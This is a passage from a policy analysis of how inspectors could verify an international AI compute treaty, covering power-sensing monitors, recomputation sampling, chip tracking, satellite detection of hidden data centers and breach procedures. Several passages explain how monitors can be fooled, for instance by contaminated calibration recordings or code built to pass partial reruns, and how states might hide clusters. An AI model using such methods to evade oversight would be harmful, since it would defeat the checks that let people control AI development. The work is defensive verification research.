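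The method depends on complete, uncontaminated recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Contamination would be harder to notice. Kimpson used 340 windows of permitted work to set the alarm level, and adding 18 windows of training made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any alarm on permitted work. Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because it still detected ordinary training. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and test the monitor with well-disguised training. Kimpson tested one chip running a small model, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform on a cluster that serves many models to many users.

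### Recomputing a sample of the work

Recomputing part of a declared job gives inspectors the most direct evidence about it. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal, has chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights while the developer keeps a transcript of the training run. Inspectors can then choose part of the run, rerun it from the recorded weights with the declared code and data, and check whether they get the next recorded weights. For inference, they would rerun a recorded prompt and compare the new answer with the recorded one.

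A match shows that the declared code and data produce the recorded result. It also lets inspectors check the job's restricted properties, such as model size or training method. It cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem that an operator might design code and data that pass a partial rerun but misrepresent the real job.

Inspectors can put a tighter bound on hidden work by combining recomputation with power readings, because after rerunning the declared job they know much more precisely how much energy it should have used. With this and other restrictions on the operator, Kimpson and colleagues reduced their bound on hidden work from 116 percent of capacity to 5.9 percent. If that figure held for 10,000 H100s, the hidden share could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than five years,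 so the same equipment could be adequate for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ but not one of 10²⁴.

The main practical obstacle is finding somewhere to rerun the work. Both sides have to trust that the computers used will produce correct results and leak nothing, which is why Harack and colleagues proposed a jointly verified data center. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure a "tall order" and suggest starting to develop it early.

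### How many checks are enough

Inspectors cannot rerun everything, so they would divide the record into equal segments, such as one chip-hour each, and pick some at random. If a fraction f of the segments is illicit, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. In a stricter example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

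The size of the data center matters, even though the formula has no term for it, because a run of a given length takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet's time. The table shows how many checks would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP in one month's records, at 40 percent utilization.

| H100s covered | Share of the month's chip-hours used by the run | Checks needed |
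|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.96% | 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096% | 3,100 |

Even 3,100 checks of one chip-hour each would use a tiny part of the fleet's capacity. The difficulty is making the records trustworthy, because the formula relies on several assumptions that an operator has reasons to undermine.

Sampling an operator's records assumes that the records are complete. If the operator never logs a secret job, no number of record checks will find it. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence of compliance until inspectors have used network taps, power readings and chip counts to confirm that the records cover nearly all the chips' time.

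Inspectors must also choose segments at random, and the operator must commit to the records before learning which ones they will pick. For network data, the operator can do this by hashing the records. Inspectors who examine every segment from a few convenient days have still sampled only those days, and an operator who can predict them can cheat on the others.

Finally, detection depends on inspectors recognizing an illicit segment when they check it. If a disguise works half the time, the chance of detection with f = 1 percent and n = 300 falls from 95 to 78 percent. Checks can also wrongly implicate honest operators. If 1 percent of honest segments fail to match because of rounding or missing files, an honest operator has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks.

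### Resolving mismatches

One failed check should start an inquiry. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor reacted as strongly to undeclared scientific computing as to training, so an alarm meant only that the chip was doing something unexpected. The operator might have made a mistake in the declaration or changed a job for a good reason.

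False alarms could overwhelm inspectors. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals, for example by investigating only when many chips raise alarms together or when power and network records differ from the declaration in the same way.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate a specific job or rack, then demand more intrusive checks there before seeking a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. A training run large enough to matter needs staff, so where instruments are inconclusive, inspectors can interview staff separately or offer them protected ways to report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs one of the few parts of the system that are ready now, but how well they work depends on how many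 people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

### Checks built into chips

Inspectors would need less outside equipment if chips could report reliably on their own work. A chip with two existing features, secure boot and confidential computing, could certify which code and data had produced a model. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's secrets, and it signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The same security features could also support location verification.

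Current chips are probably not secure enough to verify a rival government's compliance. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. China and the United States also have little reason to believe a certificate from a chip designed in the other country.

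A separate security processor could sit next to each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It would be simpler than the AI chip and easier for both sides to examine. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing it would take one to two years, and producing and installing it would take another year. Both sides would still have to rule out back doors in the processor and the case.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

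If inspectors cannot use these methods to verify how chips are being used, the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch the chips off. Inspectors then confirm that they stay off. This is much easier to check than a declared workload, because a chip without power computes nothing and a seal on a disconnected cable is easy to inspect.

The rule makes the owner bear the consequences of uncertainty. It gives operators a strong reason to accept taps and sensors, when they could otherwise benefit from keeping their systems hard to inspect. But applying it soon could be very disruptive, since methods for checking large clusters are immature and the affected chips may be running services that people depend on. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart consider a complete shutdown undesirable outside an emergency or a transition period. The rule could also be abused, because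 a rival gains if inspectors find that they cannot verify a competitor's most productive data center.

### Pilots and readiness

Two companies are testing parts of an inspection system, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small random differences between runs. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments so that a government-funded red team can try to defeat the checks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

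Amodo reports no results from either project. The closest published evidence is Kimpson's study. It used an H200 hosted by Amodo, but it tested current sensing on one chip, not the recomputation system. Lucid's project may be more informative, since most published tests use disguises chosen by the researchers who built the detector.

Expert judgments of whether verification is ready depend on how much access the experts assume. Harack and colleagues rate rules for data center computation as unverifiable today and expect the necessary work to take a few years. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if countries need it very soon, because on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology. The two views are compatible if governments would admit inspectors to their most sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that AI will be used for military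 and intelligence work, where governments are least likely to admit inspectors.

### Assurance and secrecy

Inspections can expose even more than declarations, so the most informative checks tend to be the hardest for countries to accept. Power readings can reveal when a country trains models and for how long. Recomputation requires access to code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart say could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

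Coe and Vaynman, two scholars of international relations, use this conflict to explain why arms control is rare. An agreement has to give each state enough information to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same information may help that state in a war against the rival. If a state needs so much access to judge compliance that the rival would become vulnerable, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer to limit their weapons. The conflict is worst where satellites and other outside methods are insufficient and inspectors must enter facilities that also do permitted work.

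Vaynman and Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and used for little else, so a rival can monitor them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn valuable commercial secrets. AI data centers fall somewhere in between. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips can serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

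In an August 2026 War on the Rocks article that discusses this research, Daley argues that AI makes the problem recursive, because better analysis helps inspectors find a forbidden training run but also lets them learn more from the same compliance data. A series of simple confirmations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected country has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that inspectors collect today. If it shares less in response, opponents of the agreement in the other country can use the added doubt to demand further access.

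Hashing partly resolves the conflict between preserving evidence and protecting confidential data, because the operator keeps the data and the inspector keeps only codes that reveal almost nothing about it. Power readings are harder to protect. An inspector could process them on site and keep only the alarms, but could not then re-examine the readings if a better detector became available. Negotiators would have to decide whether confidentiality matters more than the ability to re-examine the readings.

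### Who inspects, and how intensively

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 31 arms control agreements. Two teams analyzed it at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so their findings are exploratory.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, classified 99 verification mechanisms by who carried them out. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, they did so in 53 percent of cases, while bodies created by the treaty handled 26 percent and existing outside organizations 21 percent. Institutions ran 21 percent of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when one party accuses another, though 13 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Institutional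 inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while countries inspecting each other examined specific items more closely.

An AI treaty might need both kinds of access, because inspectors would have to search whole buildings to count chips and examine particular jobs in detail to recompute them. For the near term, Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements while preparing an international inspectorate. Embedded evaluators do neither job, since they work inside a company at its invitation.

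In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the same agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by whether inspections were automatic and how many stages of a weapon's life they covered. They gave less weight to inspectors' independence and to provisions for satellites and other national monitoring.

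| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements covering more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons can kill huge numbers of people, yet the convention banning them has no inspection system. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had similar weapons and similar reasons to demand access. The Iran deal fits that explanation poorly, because it ranked fourth even though inspectors examined only one side's nuclear program.

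The scores measure what treaties allow on paper, using weights the team chose, not how often inspectors caught cheating. They still suggest that danger alone will not produce strict inspections of AI. Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by specific events more readily than deep access to models and training data. Recomputation needs that deeper access, so an agreement limited to the more acceptable measures would lack the most direct check on declared work.

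## Finding undeclared data centers

A country can leave a data center off its declaration, so inspectors could account for every chip-hour at every declared site and still miss a violation. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden clusters as a separate goal. They reason that a cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but find only 30 percent of hidden sites, a cheater will build a hidden site and face a 30 percent risk. Better seals and sensors at declared sites would not raise that risk. The rule is approximate because a hidden site might cost so much that the cheater accepts a higher risk at a declared one or splits the violation between them.

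Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. They expect monitoring and chip tracking to remain workable as compute thresholds fall, because in the worst case inspectors could cut a facility's power and governments could halt chip production at a handful of factories. The search for hidden chips has no such fallback, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it will fail first. Yet two of the eight proposals they compared, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method for finding hidden sites.

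### Satellite images of cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. The building might cover only 2,000 square meters, but it would normally have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten show how this clue disappears for smaller data centers.

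| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Places with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to detect data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are weak evidence, because a method that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it doesn't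 establish where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centers, relies heavily on news, existing databases and permits to find sites. It then uses satellite images to follow construction and identify cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Its coverage has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch had identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with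 a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power available to the computers themselves.

Most of the compute missing from Epoch's map is probably not deliberately hidden. But Epoch expects to miss some sites that no news report or database mentions, and it warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, as 404 Media reported. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable at 10 megawatts. An intelligence agency could search more thoroughly than a small research group, but a government hiding a data center would also avoid issuing public permits. Companies also conceal their plans. Meta, for example, has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

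Outsiders can estimate the size of a large Chinese data center without visiting it, at least when nobody is hiding it. Epoch AI estimated in *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, is about 0.85 kilowatts. A 10-megawatt site would therefore hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and 11,800 at Colossus 2's. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit into a site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

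### Electricity records and other signals

A data center draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Monitors could search utility records for large, flat loads, but some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, have them too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A flat load can still narrow the list of suspects, especially if the building has no obvious reason to use so much power. But a rival government can withhold or falsify the records, and an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity.

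Other signals have similar weaknesses. Chips in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data, but this traffic stays inside the site, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show only the outside of a building, and a country can close its airspace. Sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. An operator can also dampen the vibrations.

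### Sales and ownership records

A hidden data center needs chips that someone has to buy. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the companies, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

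The limit is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI did not track individual chips. Epoch explains that it estimates total sales from company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports, then uses a statistical model to divide them among buyers. The results show roughly how many chips a company controls, but not which country they are in or what they are used for. A known owner could therefore supply a hidden site, particularly with its government's help. One percent of the 15.7 million chips matched to buyers would be 157,000, more than enough for a secret cluster of 100,000. The estimates also leave out unsold stock, and Epoch counts smuggled chips separately.

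However, unknown owners are not necessarily secretive. Epoch AI's "other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Records from these five American companies would cover most of the world's AI compute, but Washington would learn little from them about chips in China.

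In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because distributed training could spread one training run across many modest sites. If every new chip also went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to find only the chips that already existed when the agreement began. Each quarter of delay adds to that stock, and according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

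### Deliberate concealment

The 10,000-chip detection limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a country does try to hide one, inspectors cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but they also say that concealment has not been studied enough and that their estimates are very uncertain.

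Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, analyzed one extreme option, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, spread across 75 to 100 sealed pods. Once running 35 meters down, it would be very hard to find. In most open coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Underwater microphones might detect the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but monitors would probably have to place them inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

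Construction would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Monitors can track these ships by their transponders and use radar satellites to spot any that switch them off. Repairs would create more traffic. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour, and many faults require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. An operator could reduce repair trips by installing many spares, but at great cost.

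Teague and colleagues conclude that a country would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building than an underwater site, because technicians can make repairs there and deliveries attract little attention. A data center disguised as a smelter would also have a plausible reason to draw 100 megawatts. Teague and colleagues suggest that such sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are running, but they did not analyze these likelier hiding places in the same detail.

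The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch, so monitors who watch continuously have many months to notice one being built. If a country finishes a secret site before the agreement starts, monitors have to rely on archived images, intelligence and whatever they can detect while the site is running.

How much these limits matter depends on the rule. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need years to reach a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only days to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴. The draft's registration threshold of 16 chips is also more than 600 times smaller than the smallest site satellites can reliably detect, so enforcing it would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on people reporting violations.

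### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues organize verification into six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself once fully developed. Three rely on equipment: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The equipment is useful against hidden sites mainly if inspectors have tracked chips since manufacture, because they can't attach a meter to a chip they haven't found. People who have worked at a hidden site can tell inspectors where it is.

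Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than any of the six layers, while Koopmanschap and Barten make them the main way to find large sites. They differ partly because Baker and colleagues want methods that work against a state determined to hide its violations, whereas the 10-megawatt limit applies to sites that nobody has disguised.

Inspectors could use protected reporting and staff interviews to find hidden sites as well as to check declared ones. Interviewers would look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or break into networks without the other country's consent. But their findings are harder for third parties to check, and a government may keep evidence secret to protect its source. These are serious drawbacks if an agreement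 relies on damage to a cheater's reputation.

The treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls for monitoring people who could run a secret project. Article IX allows an international agency to interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A note to the draft cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If several of them left their jobs and disappeared, monitors would have a reason to investigate. But this monitoring would seriously intrude on people who may have done nothing wrong, and it would become less useful if AI systems could do more of the research.

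Optimists about detection expect large secret projects to leak because many people know about them, but the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many know and how likely each is to talk. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. If 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. It falls to about 10 percent if only 100 people know, or if 1,000 know but each is a tenth as likely to report it. A government can lower the risk by choosing loyal staff, telling most of them a cover story and threatening anyone who might report.

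Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective and point to strong precedents, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, partly because interviews fail if accomplices can lie undetected. The more cautious view seems right for a repressive state, where even a well-designed program may receive no reports. Leaks are most plausible at a site of 100,000 chips, which needs builders, suppliers and technicians. A smaller site employs fewer people and has less visible equipment, so informants and satellites are both less useful for finding it.

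The limits that Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge give reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research, so sites below 10 megawatts may be easier to find than the published evidence suggests. But tests of a classifier on ordinary data centers provide little evidence of how well it would detect disguised ones. The possibility of a leak gives a cheater a reason to worry, but it does not allow inspectors to certify that a country has no hidden site.

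### Combining imperfect methods

Several unreliable detection methods can together have a good chance of finding an undeclared data center. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images have a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, electricity records 40 percent, and informants 50 percent. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79 percent.

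Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent. That is reasonable for an ordinary building, but an underground site with its own generators could evade both. If its staff also live on site under guard, informants may fail as well. If 40 percent of hidden sites are beyond the reach of all three methods, and each method's average success rate stays the same, the methods must succeed 50, 67 and 83 percent of the time on the other 60 percent of sites. At least one method then works at 97 percent of those sites, so the overall chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.97, or 58 percent. If half of all hidden sites were beyond reach, it would be 50 percent, no better than with informants alone.

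Because of these shared blind spots, a search that finds nothing should reassure a government less. If it initially sees a 10 percent chance that its rival has a hidden site, an unsuccessful search should lower that to 2.3 percent when the methods are independent, but only to 4.4 percent in the 58 percent case. Adding methods that fail for different reasons helps more than adding similar ones. Aerial photographs add little to satellite images of a disguised building, since both show only its exterior. Chip records could expose the same site through its purchases.

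Combining methods also combines their false alarms. Suppose each of the three methods wrongly flags 1 percent of 30,000 innocent sites, again independently. If monitors investigate every site flagged by any method, they will have about 890 false leads. If they investigate only sites flagged by at least two, they will have about nine, but their chance of finding the hidden site falls from 79 to 35 percent. The better choice depends on how easily they can follow up a lead. Analysts could check hundreds of buildings against permits, purchase records and older images, and governments could save challenge inspections for the few that remain suspicious.

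## Deciding whether a breach occurred and how to respond

Someone has to decide whether a suspicious power reading or an unexplained building amounts to a breach, and how to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out this process in unusual detail. Its 193 members have renounced chemical weapons and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Scher and colleagues based the dispute rules in their draft AI treaty largely on this convention, so its record gives some idea of how those rules might work.

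### From alert to response

A power meter at a declared data center might detect a pattern typical of a training run when the operator has declared only inference. If neither the site's other records nor the operator's explanation accounts for the reading, inspectors ask for access. A political body then rules on whether the country broke the agreement, and governments choose a response. In an AI agreement outlined in War on the Rocks, a jointly run secretariat would handle the early steps. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access, which lets inspectors in but allows the host to protect unrelated secrets.

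The table shows who controls each stage under the chemical convention, mostly through its *Article IX*.

| Stage | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | OPCW staff or a member government notices a problem | Nobody, but staff need a government's request to open an investigation |
| Explanation | Any member can ask for one, directly or through the 41-member Executive Council | The accused state, by giving an evasive answer |
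| Access | Any member can request a challenge inspection | Three-quarters of the council, or in practice the accused state, by refusing entry |
| Finding | Inspectors report facts, and the council judges whether they show a violation | Just over a third of the council |
| Response | The council recommends measures to the full membership; grave cases can go to the UN Security Council | Just over a third of voting members, or any permanent member of the Security Council |

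The process is slow compared with AI development. The accused state has 10 days to answer, and a government still dissatisfied after 60 days can ask for a special session of all members. France and other members filed a joint request for clarification on March 5, 2026, and France was still writing to the council about it 60 days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In 60 days, 10,000 H100s could complete about 20 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

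The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Once the council calls for a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site, and officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The same 10,000 chips could still finish a forbidden run before the explanation was due, and Scher and colleagues accept that five days may be too long.

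### How much an alert proves

Most alerts will be false if most operators are honest, even with good equipment. Imagine 1,000 monitored sites, of which 2 percent, or 20, are breaking the rules. A detector catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. It flags 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 honest sites, so the chance that an alert indicates a breach is

18 / (18 + 49) = 27 percent.

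The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Chance that an alert means a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The detector catches every breach | 29% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 0.5% | 79% |
| A second, independent test with the same error rates also gives an alert | 87% |
| The initial chance of a breach is 20% instead of 2% | 82% |

Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few cheaters. A second test also helps, but recomputing the job or interviewing staff would be better than adding a second power sensor, which would probably make the same errors as the first. If half of the false alarms had a cause that always triggered both tests, two alerts would mean a breach only 39 percent of the time.

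The last row shows how two governments can see the same reading and still disagree in good faith about whether the accused cheated, so publishing the reading would not settle the argument. A rival that already saw a 20 percent chance of cheating would now be 82 percent sure, while a neutral country that started at 2 percent would still think the accused was probably innocent.

A 27 percent chance of a breach is a good reason to ask for an explanation, which is a small burden on an honest operator, but a poor basis for sanctions, which would punish an innocent party almost three times out of four. Challenge inspections fall in between, and the MIRI draft limits them to 20 a year in each country. If all 1,000 sites were in one country and inspectors picked 20 of the 67 alerts at random, they would reach only about five of the 18 violators the detector had flagged. So they would first have to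 use the explanation stage to clear most of the honest sites.

### Iklé's argument about consequences

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate over arms control paid too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh what it would gain from a violation. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when the main proposal under discussion was a ban on nuclear tests.

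Iklé expected violators to plan for the penalty as carefully as for the inspection. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes Iklé's assessment of the possible responses. International condemnation fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions are hard to sustain, because the injured country may care more about other policies than about punishing a past violation. Military measures that only restore the pre-agreement balance also deter weakly, because a cheater who is caught ends up no worse off than without a treaty. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He believed that deterrence required a punitive response, such as a military buildup that left the cheater worse off. But the injured country would have to pay for the buildup and accept a higher risk of an arms race, so a potential violator might doubt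 that the country would follow through.

A simple model, which is not Iklé's own, makes the argument more exact. Let p be the chance that others detect a violation and r the chance that they respond once they have detected it. S is the loss that the response inflicts, and G is what the cheater gains if it goes unpunished. Cheating is a bad bet when

p·r·S > (1 − p·r)·G.

Suppose the chance of detection is 50 percent (p = 0.5) and the penalty is three times the gain from cheating (S = 3G). If a response to a detected breach is certain (r = 1), the expected loss is 1.5G and the expected gain is 0.5G, so the threat deters. If r = 0.4, the expected loss falls to 0.6G and the expected gain rises to 0.8G, so cheating is worthwhile even though the chance of detection hasn't changed. With these stakes, the combined chance of detection and response has to exceed 25 percent to deter cheating, so even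 perfect detection would not deter a government that expected a response less than a quarter of the time.

The model assumes that the cheater makes a single decision, knows all four values and cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that nobody punishes an innocent country. If false alarms regularly led to sanctions, countries would have less reason to comply.

The most important assumption for AI is that a punished cheater loses G. A country that had already trained a forbidden model could keep a copy of the weights and accept the penalty. Deterrence would then require p·r·S > G, and p·r would have to exceed 33 percent instead of 25. With p = 0.5, a 60 percent chance of a response would deter a country that would lose G but not one that would keep it. Detection before the training run ends is therefore worth more than detection afterward.

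Roberts, writing 40 years after Iklé, found that governments had more ways to respond than Iklé had foreseen, including standing treaty organizations and action by the UN Security Council. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions had helped get North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted.

Roberts also described two obstacles that Iklé had not anticipated. One was distrust of the accuser. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts added that allies may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it. The other obstacle was that a violation of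 a large treaty may not threaten most of its members. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. An AI agreement would have the same problem unless governments far from the violator believed that a forbidden model endangered them too.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections easy to start. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the accused state receives the request. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

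No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request a challenge inspection. Nuclear inspectors have a comparable power, the special inspection, but have rarely used it.

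Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments tend not to invoke these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. The rules also discourage accusations. The accusing government has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The council then reviews whether the request was abusive and can consider charging the accuser for the inspection. If inspectors arrive after a cleanup and find nothing, the accused can claim vindication.

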